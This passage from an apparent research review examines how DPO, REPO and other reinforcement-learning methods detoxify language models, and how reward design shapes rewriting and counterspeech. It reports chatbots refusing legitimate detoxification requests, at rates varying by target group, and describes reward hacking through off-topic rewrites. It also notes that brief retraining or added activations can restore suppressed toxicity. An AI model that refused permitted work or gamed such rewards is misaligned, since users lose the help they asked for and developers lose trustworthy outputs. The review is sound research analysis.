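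The next step was to find where the toxicity comes from. Each layer of GPT-2 medium contains 4,096 neurons, and each neuron has a key vector and a value vector. The key vector determines when the neuron responds, and the value vector is what it adds to the residual stream:

activation = f( key · x )

contribution = activation × value vector

Here x is the residual stream, and f is a function that leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and turns negative ones into numbers at or just below zero. Researchers can see which words a neuron promotes by converting its value vector directly into word scores. One neuron in GPT-2 medium promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant", and several others promote swear words. Lee and colleagues selected the 128 neurons whose value vectors were closest in direction to the probe, and these are the "toxic neurons" discussed in the later debate.

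### The first account of DPO

Lee and colleagues then trained GPT-2 medium with DPO, using 24,576 pairs of harmless and deliberately toxic continuations. Average toxicity fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Yet the weights barely changed, and every set of them, including the value vectors of the toxic neurons, pointed in almost exactly the same direction as before.

After DPO, the toxic neurons responded less strongly. Tiny adjustments across the earlier layers had added up to a consistent shift in the residual stream, which no longer matched those neurons' keys. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO had bypassed the model's ability to write toxic text without removing it. They suspect that the KL penalty is responsible, since it discourages large changes.

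If the toxic neurons are intact, making them easier to trigger should bring the toxicity back. When Lee and colleagues did this to seven of them, toxicity rose to 0.458, slightly above its level before DPO, with no loss of fluency. This is strong evidence that GPT-2 medium can still produce toxic text after DPO, but weaker evidence that DPO works mainly by making these neurons less active, because amplifying a neuron can add toxicity even if it played little part in the original reduction.

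### What activation patching found

Activation patching can distinguish between the two claims. Researchers take the original model, set the activations of chosen neurons to the values they have in the DPO-trained model, and change nothing else. If those neurons account for the effect of DPO, toxicity should fall as much as it does after DPO.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) ran this test on four models in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* The team included Lee, who led the first study. They patched the 256 neurons most closely aligned with each model's toxicity probe, twice as many as in the first study, and scored the output with the Detoxify classifier.

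| Model | Toxicity, original | After DPO | Toxic neurons patched | Share of DPO's reduction | Four larger groups patched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 24% | 0.139 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% | 0.138 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3% | 0.278 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% | 0.260 |

The first account therefore leaves most of the reduction in toxicity unexplained. It was a reasonable guess for GPT-2 medium, the model it came from, where 256 toxic neurons make up only 0.26% of all neurons but account for 24% of the reduction. In Llama and Gemma, toxic neurons account for very little of it.

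The rest comes from small shifts spread over the whole network. After DPO, between 52% and 58% of neurons push less towards toxicity than before, and the others push more. The decreases slightly outweigh the increases in layer after layer. Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons whose push decreased into four groups, according to whether the value vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether the activation was positive or negative before training. The activations in this table are invented to show how each group lowers toxicity, but the last two columns give the groups' actual shares.

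| Value vector | Activation before → after | Alignment with toxicity | Contribution to toxicity | Share in GPT-2 medium | Share in Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Towards toxicity | 0.40 → 0.36 | +0.5 | 0.20 → 0.18 | 6.9% | 25.4% |
| Towards toxicity | −0.10 → −0.14 | +0.5 | −0.05 → −0.07 | 39.1% | 24.4% |
| Away from toxicity | 0.40 → 0.44 | −0.5 | −0.20 → −0.22 | 3.2% | 24.6% |
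| Away from toxicity | −0.10 → −0.06 | −0.5 | 0.05 → 0.03 | 50.9% | 25.5% |

The contribution falls by 0.02 in each row. The first account covered only neurons of the kind in the top row. Neurons with negative activations are easy to overlook because each one has so little effect, but they make up about half of all neurons in the three newer models and 87% in GPT-2 medium.

Patching all four groups reproduced most of DPO's reduction in toxicity in Llama and Gemma and exceeded it in the other two models. The four groups cover every possible combination of signs, so together they are all the neurons whose push towards toxicity fell. Patching these neurons and leaving out those that moved the other way would be expected to lower toxicity, so the result explains less than it may seem to.

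A second experiment is more convincing because it uses no information from the DPO-trained model. Yang and colleagues changed the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1%, each in the direction that should reduce toxicity. This reduced toxicity about as much as DPO did in Llama, and more than DPO did in the other three models. But it also made Llama's continuations match real Wikipedia text less closely, lowering the score from 0.225 to 0.196, compared with 0.221 after DPO.

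In both accounts, the original abilities survive. Yang and colleagues also suggest that a small disturbance anywhere in the network could undo the protection because it is spread so thinly. Their experiments do not test this, and one could equally argue that protection spread over hundreds of thousands of neurons is harder to remove by accident.

It is also unclear how much of this applies to PPO or GRPO. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, trained three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with six methods and tested how easily a linear probe could distinguish preferred from rejected answers. The task stayed about as easy after PPO and tended to become easier after GRPO, but it became harder after DPO in two of the three models. The researchers used general preference data, not toxic text, and did not test which internal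 changes caused the models' behaviour. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that every method hides toxicity the way DPO does.

### REPO: training on the internal states

If DPO leaves the harmful directions in place, a natural response is to train against them directly. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, from February 2026, introduces a method called REPO that tries to do this. It uses the same kind of pairs as DPO, but adds a small second network, the discriminator, which reads the model's internal state at each token and guesses whether the token comes from a harmless or a toxic continuation. The discriminator trains to guess correctly, while the language model trains to make it fail:

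minimise α · (KL divergence from the original model on harmless text) − (1 − α) · (the discriminator's error)

If the discriminator gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9, its error is −log 0.9, or 0.11. If it can only guess, it gives every token a probability of 0.5 and its error is 0.69. The language model improves its score by moving the internal states of toxic text towards those of harmless text. Since the model computes its next-token probabilities from the final internal state, matching states would produce matching probabilities, and toxic words would be no more likely after toxic text than after harmless text. The KL term keeps the model from ruining its ordinary writing to achieve this.

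The researchers compared REPO with DPO and three other methods. NPO (negative preference optimization) trains the model away from the toxic examples. RMU pushes the model's internal states for toxic text in a random direction. Circuit breakers disrupt the internal states associated with harmful output. After detoxifying each model, the researchers briefly trained it again on a few toxic examples and measured how much toxicity returned. The table shows average toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts, where the original models scored 0.513 (GPT-2 medium) and 0.486 (Gemma 2B).

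| Method | GPT-2 medium, detoxified | After retraining | Gemma 2B, detoxified | After retraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| REPO | 0.206 | 0.294 | 0.215 | 0.257 |
| DPO | 0.224 | 0.357 | 0.244 | 0.304 |
| NPO | 0.230 | 0.377 | 0.439 | 0.461 |
| RMU | 0.363 | 0.463 | 0.356 | 0.579 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.332 | 0.678 | 0.412 | 0.402 |

REPO gives the lowest toxicity in every column, but it differs from DPO only in degree. Retraining undid 46% of DPO's reduction on GPT-2 medium and 25% on Gemma, compared with 29% and 15% of REPO's. A model from which toxicity had been erased should not relearn it this quickly from a few examples, so even REPO seems to leave some of it in place.

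The researchers also retrained the models on harmless text, which can accidentally weaken safety training. On GPT-2 medium, toxicity rose only slightly, from 0.224 to 0.237 for DPO and from 0.206 to 0.207 for REPO. For Gemma, DPO's reported figures after harmless and toxic retraining are identical to three decimal places on both test sets. This looks like a copying error, so that comparison is best disregarded.

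Two further tests did not change the model's weights. In one, an automated search looked for prompts that would push the model's internal states back towards those of the original. Toxicity on GPT-2 medium rose to 0.660 for DPO but only to 0.208 for REPO, which is REPO's clearest advantage. The other test removed the direction in which detoxification had shifted the internal states. If DPO merely adds an offset, as Lee and colleagues proposed, this should restore much of the toxicity. On GPT-2 medium it restored some, raising toxicity from 0.224 to 0.315 for DPO and slightly more, from 0.206 to 0.308, for REPO. Part of REPO's effect on that model therefore also seems to be a removable offset. On Gemma, this test had almost no effect on either method.

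Some of REPO's advantage may come from changing the model more. Its learning rate was five times DPO's on both models, and it changed GPT-2's weights much more. The researchers cite earlier work in which models whose weights had changed more from the original were harder to retrain. Comparing REPO with a DPO model whose weights had changed as much would show how much the discriminator adds.

How much toxicity REPO erases also depends on how good the discriminator is. Toxicity on GPT-2 small fell from 0.512 to 0.240 with a simpler, linear discriminator, and to 0.191 with the standard two-layer version. The linear version presumably left traces of toxicity that a two-layer network could detect, and a larger network might detect traces that the two-layer version misses.

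REPO had little effect on measured general ability. Gemma's accuracy on the MMLU exam questions was 41.8% before training and 42.2% after either REPO or DPO. GPT-2 small's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 28.0 to 28.2, while its perplexity on toxic continuations rose from 18 to 71, as intended. But a model whose internal states no longer separate toxic from harmless text might also be worse at recognising abuse, explaining it or helping a moderator deal with it. Neither MMLU nor perplexity on Wikipedia would reveal such a loss.

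### Training in English and testing in other languages

Researchers can also find out what detoxification changes by training a model in one language and testing it in another. If DPO only taught the model to avoid certain English words, its Spanish or Korean output should stay as toxic as before.

Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, trained six models on the 24,576 English pairs that Lee and colleagues had used, then tested the models in 17 languages, including Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Indonesian and Russian. The prompts came from RTP-LX, a collection of about 1,000 prompts that professionals translated from RealToxicityPrompts or wrote for a particular language. The researchers generated 25 continuations per prompt with each model and scored them with Perspective. Diversity here is the share of distinct two-token sequences.

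| Model | Toxicity probability, average of 17 languages | Perplexity | Diversity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| mGPT, 1.3B | 46.8% → 3.9% | 18.7 → 23.7 | 0.825 → 0.807 |
| BLOOM, 1.7B | 45.6% → 6.3% | 18.6 → 25.4 | 0.816 → 0.819 |
| BLOOM, 7.1B | 49.2% → 14.5% | 19.1 → 21.6 | 0.810 → 0.812 |
| Llama 2, 7B | 55.5% → 21.4% | 14.3 → 17.0 | 0.801 → 0.756 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 64.2% → 20.1% | 16.3 → 19.9 | 0.803 → 0.743 |
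| Aya-23, 8B | 56.8% → 23.2% | 15.8 → 18.3 | 0.781 → 0.660 |

The reductions are large in every language, so DPO must change something that the languages share. The larger models improved less, but this may have nothing to do with size. To save memory, Li, Yong and Bach trained less than 2% of the parameters in the models with 7 billion or more, but all the parameters in the two smaller models.

The researchers attribute this to multilingual toxic neurons. In mGPT, they found 36 neurons, out of 196,608, that promote toxic words and respond to toxic prompts. Some promote words for the same idea in several languages. After English DPO, the 36 neurons' activations fell in all 17 languages. When the researchers manually turned these neurons down in the original model, its average toxicity across the languages fell from 0.175 to 0.032.

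This experiment shows that these neurons can control toxicity in many languages, but it doesn't confirm the first account of DPO, because it doesn't show that DPO works mainly through them. Li, Yong and Bach chose how far to turn the neurons down, whereas patching would use the amount by which DPO actually changed them. The patching results from the other four models suggest that DPO probably doesn't work mainly through these neurons. Small shifts spread over many neurons could carry over between languages just as well, provided the languages share the same internal directions.

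Bilingual sentence retrieval can measure how much two languages share inside a model. The researchers took 200 toxic prompts in English and another language and checked how often mGPT's internal state for a sentence was closest to that of its translation. Languages with more matches tended to have larger drops in toxicity after DPO training in English, with a correlation of 0.73. Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Dutch, Swedish, German and French had the most matches and the largest drops. Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech had the smallest drops.

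A correlation of 0.73 means that retrieval accuracy accounts for about half of the variation between languages. Retrieval accuracy may simply reflect how much text mGPT was trained on in each language, since the four weakest languages also had the least. Developers can still use it as an easy way to guess where English training will fall short. However, the study covers only languages that Perspective can score, so this method is untested for the languages that need it most.

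A later experiment seems to contradict these results. In *Breaking mBad! Supervised Fine-tuning for Cross-Lingual Detoxification*, Beniwal, Kim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Aya Expanse, a multilingual model with 8 billion parameters, on 300 harmless sentences in one language and measured its toxicity in seven. Training on Spanish lowered average toxicity from 23.1 to 12.6 on a 100-point scale, and training on German lowered it to 13.7. But training on English raised it to 25.0, and training on Hindi to 32.6.

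But English training also made the model slightly more toxic in English, so there was no improvement to carry over to other languages. This is probably because supervised fine-tuning on harmless sentences gives the model examples to imitate but, unlike DPO, no toxic examples to avoid, and 300 sentences is a small training set. The experiment is stronger evidence that this kind of fine-tuning gives erratic results than that detoxification stays within one language.

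*A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) nevertheless concludes that safety training transfers unreliably between languages, and that methods that work in English often do worse in languages with little training data or complex word forms. The weak results for Hindi and Korean are consistent with this. A developer can reasonably expect English DPO to help in other European languages, but has to test it in each language before relying on it.

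### Recovering the reward from a trained model

Someone who receives a detoxified model usually cannot see the reward used to train it. Inverse reinforcement learning is a way to estimate a reward that would explain the model's behaviour. If this worked well, an auditor could check what a company had actually trained its model to avoid.

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tested the idea on two small Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They first trained the models with PPO against a toxicity classifier, so they knew the true reward. They then treated outputs from after the training as good examples and outputs from before it as bad ones, and looked for a reward that scored the good ones higher:

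R(output) = w · h(output) + b

Here h is the model's internal state, and training adjusts only the weights w and the constant b. The loss is larger when the toxic output in a pair gets the higher reward.

On a test set that was half toxic and half harmless, the recovered reward classified 84.2% of sentences correctly for the smaller model and 88.5% for the larger. Joselowitz and colleagues also trained fresh copies of the models with the recovered rewards. For the smaller model, toxicity probability fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, about the same as the 6.7% reached by training with the true reward.

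The accuracy figures show that the recovered reward can detect toxicity, but not that it matches the true reward. A faithful copy would reproduce the original classifier's mistakes, yet the recovered rewards slightly outperformed that classifier. The recovered reward also has the same formula as a linear probe, and the probes described earlier show that a model's internal states already contain a good deal of information about toxicity. PPO barely changed the larger Pythia model's behaviour, lowering its toxicity probability from 23.7% to 22.2%, yet its recovered reward was more accurate than the smaller model's. Much of that accuracy probably came from information about toxicity that the model already contained before PPO.

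The method also depends on the first round of training succeeding. When PPO went badly, the reward recovered from the smaller model was right 50% of the time, no better than chance, and training with it raised toxicity probability to 16.5%. Joselowitz and colleagues suggest using such failures to detect faulty training.

A more basic limit is that many different rewards explain the same behaviour. Suppose one reward gives civil replies 1, insults −1 and threats −10, and another gives civil replies 1, threats −1 and insults −10. Both rank every civil reply above every toxic one, so an auditor can't tell from pairs of civil and toxic replies whether the training punished threats or insults more. Eight of the rewards that Joselowitz and colleagues recovered from the smaller model classified about equally well but differed widely in the scores they gave toxic and harmless sentences. The researchers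 regard this variety as useful because a developer can choose the reward that suits the task, but it is a serious weakness for an audit, which aims to find the reward the company actually used.

Members of the same group later tried to narrow the set of possible rewards. In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) give extra weight to pairs that the recovered reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally, and require a wider gap between the scores of the two outputs. They prove that this leaves fewer possible rewards, and report that models trained with the recovered reward become less toxic than with the standard method. But any added requirement rules out some rewards, and this one helps only if the pairs are labelled correctly. The method assumes that the output from after training is always the better one. Where the trained model wrote the more toxic reply, the wider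 gap makes the recovered reward less accurate.

*The Alignment Auditor* (2025) estimates a range of plausible rewards, which narrows as evidence comes in, and flags the texts on which the estimate is unreliable. For an auditor, this cautious approach is more useful than estimating a single reward that classifies well but may still be the wrong one.

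## Can a model rewrite or answer a hateful message without losing the point?

A forum could offer the writer of an abusive comment a civil version before the comment appears, or it could post counterspeech, a reply that challenges the abuse. Besides being harmless, a rewrite has to keep the writer's meaning, and a reply has to address the writer's claims. Reinforcement learning has made rewrites more civil with little loss of similarity to the original, at least on automatic measures. Models trained with it can also write replies that a classifier predicts will calm a conversation, but nobody has shown that these replies do so.

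### Rewarding civility and similarity together

If the reward were only a toxicity classifier's score, a model could turn every insult into a remark about the weather. Developers therefore add a second score for similarity of meaning. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Text Detoxification*, used this reward:

reward = λ · P( rewrite is non-toxic ) + similarity( original, rewrite )

A classifier supplies the first term. The second term is the similarity between the two texts. A network called Sentence-BERT turns each text into a list of numbers, and the similarity is close to 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts are unrelated. The number λ sets how much civility counts.

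Suppose λ is 1 and someone writes, "Only an idiot would close the library, and the council never thinks about pensioners." The scores below are invented:

| Output | P(non-toxic) | Similarity | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The original, unchanged | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| "Have a nice day." | 0.99 | 0.05 | 1.04 |
| "I can't help with that." | 0.99 | 0.03 | 1.02 |
| "Closing the library is a mistake, and the council never thinks about pensioners." | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.75 |

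Yu and colleagues first used supervised fine-tuning to train two chat models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on a fifth of ParaDetox's human-written training pairs, leaving out any with a similarity below 0.5. They then trained the models with GRPO on all the toxic training sentences, using four versions per sentence and no human rewrites. This saves money because toxic sentences are easy to find and good rewrites are expensive.

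The test used 671 other ParaDetox sentences and a different toxicity classifier. The joint score multiplies civility, similarity and fluency for each sentence and averages the results.

| Source of the rewrites | Non-toxic | Similarity | Fluent | Joint score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 95.5% | 77.3 | 88.2% | 65.4 |
| Llama, fine-tuned on all the pairs | 86.1% | 83.1 | 93.1% | 65.4 |
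| Llama, a fifth of the pairs, then GRPO | 96.0% | 82.4 | 88.4% | 69.6 |
| Qwen, fine-tuned on all the pairs | 90.3% | 83.1 | 90.2% | 66.9 |
| Qwen, a fifth of the pairs, then GRPO | 93.7% | 83.9 | 87.3% | 68.3 |

GRPO raised the share of Llama's rewrites that were non-toxic by 10 points, and the rewrites stayed almost as similar to the originals as before. Fluency fell, probably because the reward had no term for it. The joint score improved more on text from another collection, rising from 44.5 to 51.3 for Llama and from 40.6 to 51.9 for Qwen. Fine-tuning before GRPO still mattered a great deal. When Yu and colleagues applied GRPO to Llama without it, the joint score on ParaDetox was only 52.7.

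Both models got higher joint scores than the human rewrites, mostly because people changed more of the wording. This doesn't mean the models are better at the task, since similarity scores drop for necessary changes as well as careless ones. Yu and colleagues did not ask people to judge the results.

### What human judges thought

People judged the entries to the PAN 2024 shared task, a competition in rewriting toxic text in nine languages. Najafi, Tavan and Colreavy (2024), in *Marsan at PAN 2024 TextDetox*, entered a model with 7 billion parameters that they had fine-tuned on pairs and then trained with PPO. Their reward was the classifier's non-toxic score minus a KL penalty. They left a term for similarity in meaning to future work, but PPO still raised similarity on the English development data from 0.875 to 0.89, and the non-toxic score from 0.796 to 0.808. Presumably the fine-tuned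 model already wrote close rewrites, and the KL penalty kept it from drifting from them.

Crowd workers rated 100 of the entry's rewrites per language. The English rewrites scored 0.89 and came second, while the Russian ones scored 0.70 and came seventh. The organisers' automatic joint score was nearly the same for both languages, at 0.504 and 0.508, so the crowd workers seem to have noticed problems in the Russian text that the automatic measures missed. They did not rate rewrites from the model before PPO, so their scores don't show how much the reinforcement learning helped.

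Ziegenbein, Skitalinskaya and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Rewriting of Inappropriate Argumentation using Reinforcement Learning from Machine Feedback*, worked on whole arguments of up to 220 words. An argument can be inappropriate without being abusive, for example because it is wildly emotional or shows no interest in other opinions. Changing a few words may not fix that, so the model was free to delete and add content. The reward was

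α · similarity + (1 − α) · appropriateness

minus a KL penalty, with existing classifiers supplying both scores. There were no pairs to learn from. The researchers prompted Alpaca, a version of LLaMA tuned to follow instructions, and then trained it with PPO on about 35,500 arguments that a classifier had labelled inappropriate. They trained several versions with different values of α and had annotators compare the results.

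The annotators preferred the more appropriate rewrites, even when these were less similar to the originals. The trained model also did better than people who had rewritten the same arguments. But the annotators were readers, and a post's writer may care more about similarity. In the paper's main example, the model makes a post about abortion calmer and gives it a more open ending. Readers may well like that ending, but the writer had not expressed that openness.

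### The off-topic shortcut

When a reward adds several scores together, a high score on one can make up for a low score on another. Wang (2026), in *AMEND*, points out that a rewrite can therefore change the subject and still score well. Wang combines three scores:

0.55 · (1 − toxicity) + 0.30 · similarity + 0.15 · fluency

Suppose a model rewrites a rude complaint about a bus driver in two ways. One rewrite is a pleasant sentence about the weather, and the other keeps the complaint and some of the rudeness.

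| Rewrite | Toxicity | Similarity | Fluency | Weighted sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Off-topic | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.539 + 0.030 + 0.143 = 0.71 |
| Faithful | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.303 + 0.255 + 0.135 = 0.69 |

The sentence about the weather scores higher. Moving 0.02 of the weight from non-toxicity to similarity would reverse the order, but a faithful rewrite with a toxicity of 0.50 would still score lower than the weather sentence.

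AMEND avoids the problem by setting minimum scores. A rewrite needs a similarity of at least 0.72 and a fluency of at least 0.70 to be ranked, and if no rewrite qualifies, the program rejects them all. The off-topic sentence fails with a similarity of 0.10, so the program chooses the faithful one. That rewrite is still somewhat rude, so the program can request one more edit of the offending words.

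AMEND prompts a 4-billion-parameter model to write candidates in three styles and then picks one, without any training. Wang tested it on sets of 100 sentences with simple automatic measures such as word overlap, and did not compare the minimums with the plain weighted sum on the same candidates. The experiments therefore don't show how often the shortcut occurs, but the argument about scoring applies to any reward that adds scores. The danger is greater in reinforcement learning, because training makes high-scoring off-topic rewrites more likely.

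With a minimum, though, the model learns nothing from a sentence if all four of GRPO's candidates fall below it and get a reward of zero. Multiplying the scores instead lets small improvements still raise the reward a little. The off-topic rewrite then gets 0.98 × 0.10 × 0.95, or 0.09, and the faithful one gets 0.55 × 0.85 × 0.90, or 0.42. Yu and colleagues multiplied the scores in their test but added them in their reward. Similarity still held up in their experiment, perhaps because the model had learned from faithful rewrites first.

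### When the point itself is hateful

Rewarding a rewrite for similarity to the original makes sense only if the message has a point worth keeping. Suppose a post calls an ethnic group by a slur and demands that the town drive them out. Removing the slur still leaves a demand to expel an ethnic group, and removing that demand too would leave nothing to rewrite. The similarity reward favours keeping the demand, and a classifier that mainly detects rude words may not penalise it.

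Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their method handles implicit toxicity badly, partly because the training data contains few examples of it. They also warn that people could use such a system to disguise harmful intent and get past moderators. They recommend human oversight, which seems necessary at least for deciding whether a forum should rewrite a message or remove it.

Rewriting can also destroy a legitimate point. In one example that Yu and colleagues put in a prompt, the original comment accuses the Catholic Church of welcoming unrepentant rapists more readily than married gay people. The civil version, "The church is full of unrighteous people", drops that accusation and condemns far more people than the original did.

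### Models that refuse to rewrite

Chatbots often refuse this task, probably because their safety training makes them likely to refuse any request that contains hateful text. When Yu and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 for rewrites without giving it examples, it refused 278 of the 671 test sentences. Adding five examples to the prompt reduced this to 213, and GRPO without fine-tuning reduced it to 99. GRPO probably had this effect because of the similarity term in the reward. A refusal is civil but scores low on similarity, so it earns much less than a decent rewrite, as the invented library scores show.

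In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) asked nine models, including GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B, to detoxify toxic posts from three English collections while preserving their meaning. Refusal rates ranged from about 3% to 32%, depending on the model and the collection, but these rates include rewrites with added moralising, so outright refusals were rarer. Another model, Phi-4, labelled the answers and agreed with human annotators on 87% of a sample of 200. All nine models are at least a year old, and current ones may refuse less.

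To find out which targets trigger refusals, Im and colleagues calculated a ratio for each:

ratio = share of refused posts that mention the target / share of all posts that mention it

On average, refused posts mentioned a nationality 1.63 times as often as posts overall. The ratio was next highest for religion (1.49), followed by political ideology (1.36), and was lowest for gender or sex (0.81). A tool built on these models would therefore help less often with attacks on foreigners or religious minorities than with sexist abuse.

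The models may be reacting to how toxic a post is rather than to which group it targets. Refused posts tended to have higher toxicity scores, and the ratios do not separate the two influences. If attacks on nationalities were more toxic on average, they would lead to more refusals even from a model that treated every group alike. Swear words seem to matter less, since only about a fifth of the refused posts in one collection contained any.

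Refusals also varied by language. Gemma 2 9B refused more than 40% of Spanish posts, while GPT-4o mini refused only 0.44% of Chinese ones. Im and colleagues used this difference to reduce refusals of English posts. They translated the posts into Chinese, had GPT-4o mini rewrite them, and translated the results back, which cut refusals on one collection from 11.8% to 1.1%. But they suspect that the models refuse less in Chinese because they are worse at recognising hate in it, in which case the rewrites may be worse too. Translating twice also gives the meaning more chances to change. The final texts were only moderately similar to the originals, scoring 0.35 on a scale where 1 means identical.

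### Rewarding a good reply

A counterspeech reply should disagree with the hateful message, so similarity to the original is no use as a reward. Hengle, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Intent-conditioned and Non-toxic Counterspeech Generation using Multi-Task Instruction Tuning with RLAIF*, used three classifiers in its place. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback.) Their system, CoARL, starts from Google's FLAN-T5 and learns in three phases:

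1. The model learns to explain offensive statements, including whom they target, what they imply and how they might make people feel.
2. It learns to write replies of four kinds: positive, informative, questioning and denouncing. The researchers collected 13,952 such replies to 3,488 hateful statements for training and testing.
3. PPO trains it to raise the average of three scores.

reward = [ (1 − stance) / 2 + argument quality + (1 − toxicity) ] / 3

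Stance runs from −1, when the reply fully opposes the hateful statement, to 1, when it fully supports it. The other two scores run from 0 to 1. The values in this table are invented:

| Reply | Stance | Argument quality | Toxicity | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rebuts the claim politely | −0.6 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.83 |
| Insults the person who wrote it | −0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.58 |
| Makes a good argument about something else | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.77 |

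The third reply shows that the off-topic shortcut exists here too. Only the stance score depends on the hateful message, and a reply that ignores the message still gets half of that score.

On automatic measures, reinforcement learning changed little except toxicity, which fell from 0.101 to 0.067. Average stance moved from −0.112 to −0.130 and argument quality from 0.815 to 0.824. Human evaluators saw a much larger difference. A panel of 35 people from language technology and social science judged CoARL's replies more effective as arguments than those of the version without reinforcement learning in 81% of comparisons, and more relevant in 72%. They also preferred its arguments to those of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, in 62% of comparisons, although GPT-3.5's arguments had scored higher on the automatic measure. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning improved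 the replies for readers, but the evaluators were not the people who post hateful messages.

### Rewarding a predicted outcome

Hong, Blanco and colleagues (2024), in *Outcome-Constrained Large Language Models for Countering Hate Speech*, tried to reward what happens after a reply. They collected Reddit threads in which someone had answered a hateful comment and measured how uncivil the rest of each conversation was:

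incivility = 0.8 · Σ √(uncivil comments by each user) − 0.2 · Σ √(civil comments by each user)

Because of the square roots, uncivil comments add more when they come from several users than when they come from one. Four comments from one user add 0.8 × √4, or 1.6, whereas four comments from four different users add 0.8 × 4, or 3.2.

The researchers sorted the conversations into low, medium and high incivility, and trained a classifier to predict the level from the hateful comment and the reply alone. The reward was 2 for a prediction of low incivility, 1 for medium and 0 for high. A second version predicted what the hateful commenter would do next, with a reward of 2 for returning with a comment that was not hateful, 1 for staying away, and 0 for returning with more hate. The researchers then used PPO to train Llama 2 7B on one reward or the other, with the usual KL penalty.

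The classifier predicted that civil conversation would follow for 23% of the test comments when the untrained model replied, and for 77% after the model was trained for civility. But the same classifier supplied the reward, and it is weak. On real conversations, only 32% of its predictions of low incivility were right. Hong and colleagues argue that comparing two replies is easier, and that in earlier work such models did reasonably well at picking the one that led to the more civil conversation, with F1 scores between 0.66 and 0.75. That supports using the classifier to compare replies like those it learned from, but a trained model's replies may be very different.

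Two human annotators also read 50 replies from each of three methods and judged whether each reply seemed likely to stop the spread of hate and encourage constructive conversation.

| Method | Classifier predicts a civil aftermath | Annotators judge the reply effective |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt for ten civil replies, keep the one the classifier likes best | 86% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning | 77% | 72% |
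| Fine-tuning on an existing set of counterspeech | 23% | 80% |

The two measures rank the methods in opposite orders. The gap between 72% and 80% is only four replies and could easily be due to chance, and the annotators initially agreed on just 64% of cases. Still, the method with the best predictions did worst with people, so it is hard to treat the prediction as a measure of effectiveness. Many of that method's replies were long, and some were written as essays or letters.

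Hong and colleagues also applied the civility reward to a model they had already fine-tuned on replies from crowd workers. The ratio of different words to total words fell to 0.00 after rounding, compared with 0.09 for the human replies, so the model was probably repeating one reply or a handful of them. Its text still scored higher for quality than the human replies because quality was scored one reply at a time.

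*Assessing the Human Likeness of AI-Generated Counterspeech* (Song, Mamidisetty and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by members of the same group, tested whether counterspeech from several methods could pass for human writing. A simple classifier distinguished the outcome-trained replies from human ones almost perfectly, but did less well on the fine-tuned model's replies, with an F1 score of 0.86. Machine-written replies were generally more polite and less specific. This could make them less useful, since *Is Safer Better?* (2024) found that replies aimed at the hateful part of a message, or at what it implies, were better than general attacks on the whole message.

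### Evidence from real conversations

Hong and colleagues did not post their replies, because they considered experiments on real conversations difficult and arguably unethical. Podolak, Łukasik and colleagues (2023), in *LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech*, posted 753 machine-written replies under Polish tweets that attacked Ukrainian refugees and compared these tweets with others that got no such reply. Engagement with the hateful tweets fell, and among tweets with at least ten views it fell by more than 20%. This effect was measured on real users, but fewer interactions with a tweet do not show that the conversation became more civil or that anyone changed their mind. The experiment also did not test whether training on predicted outcomes would have made the replies work better.

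Findings on counterspeech in general are also mixed. A review, *Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation* (2023), found that counterspeech reduced further hate in some studies and provoked more in others. *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2024) notes that some researchers have found machine-written replies less persuasive than human ones. According to *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026), it is still unclear which kinds work under which conditions, and most systems consider mainly the hateful message, with little attention to the surrounding conversation or the person who wrote it. A classifier with the same limited information cannot learn when a reply that calms one person will provoke another. A proper test of the reward would post replies from the trained and untrained models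 at random under similar comments and record what people write next, with safeguards for those involved.

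## What did reinforcement learning add to early cyberbullying and toxicity detectors?

Reinforcement learning added very little to detectors that judge one post at a time, because earning the most reward is the same goal as getting the most labels right. It is more useful when decisions depend on each other, such as when a system must choose which classifier to run next. Unlike some newer detectors trained with GRPO, none of the detectors in this section writes out its reasoning before choosing a label.

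### Q-Bully and its table of words

To treat detection as reinforcement learning, a researcher has to define the state (the information the detector receives), the actions (what it can do), the reward (a score for each action) and the episode (one complete run from the first state to the last). In the simplest version, the state is a post, the actions are the labels "toxic" and "harmless", and the episode ends after one label.

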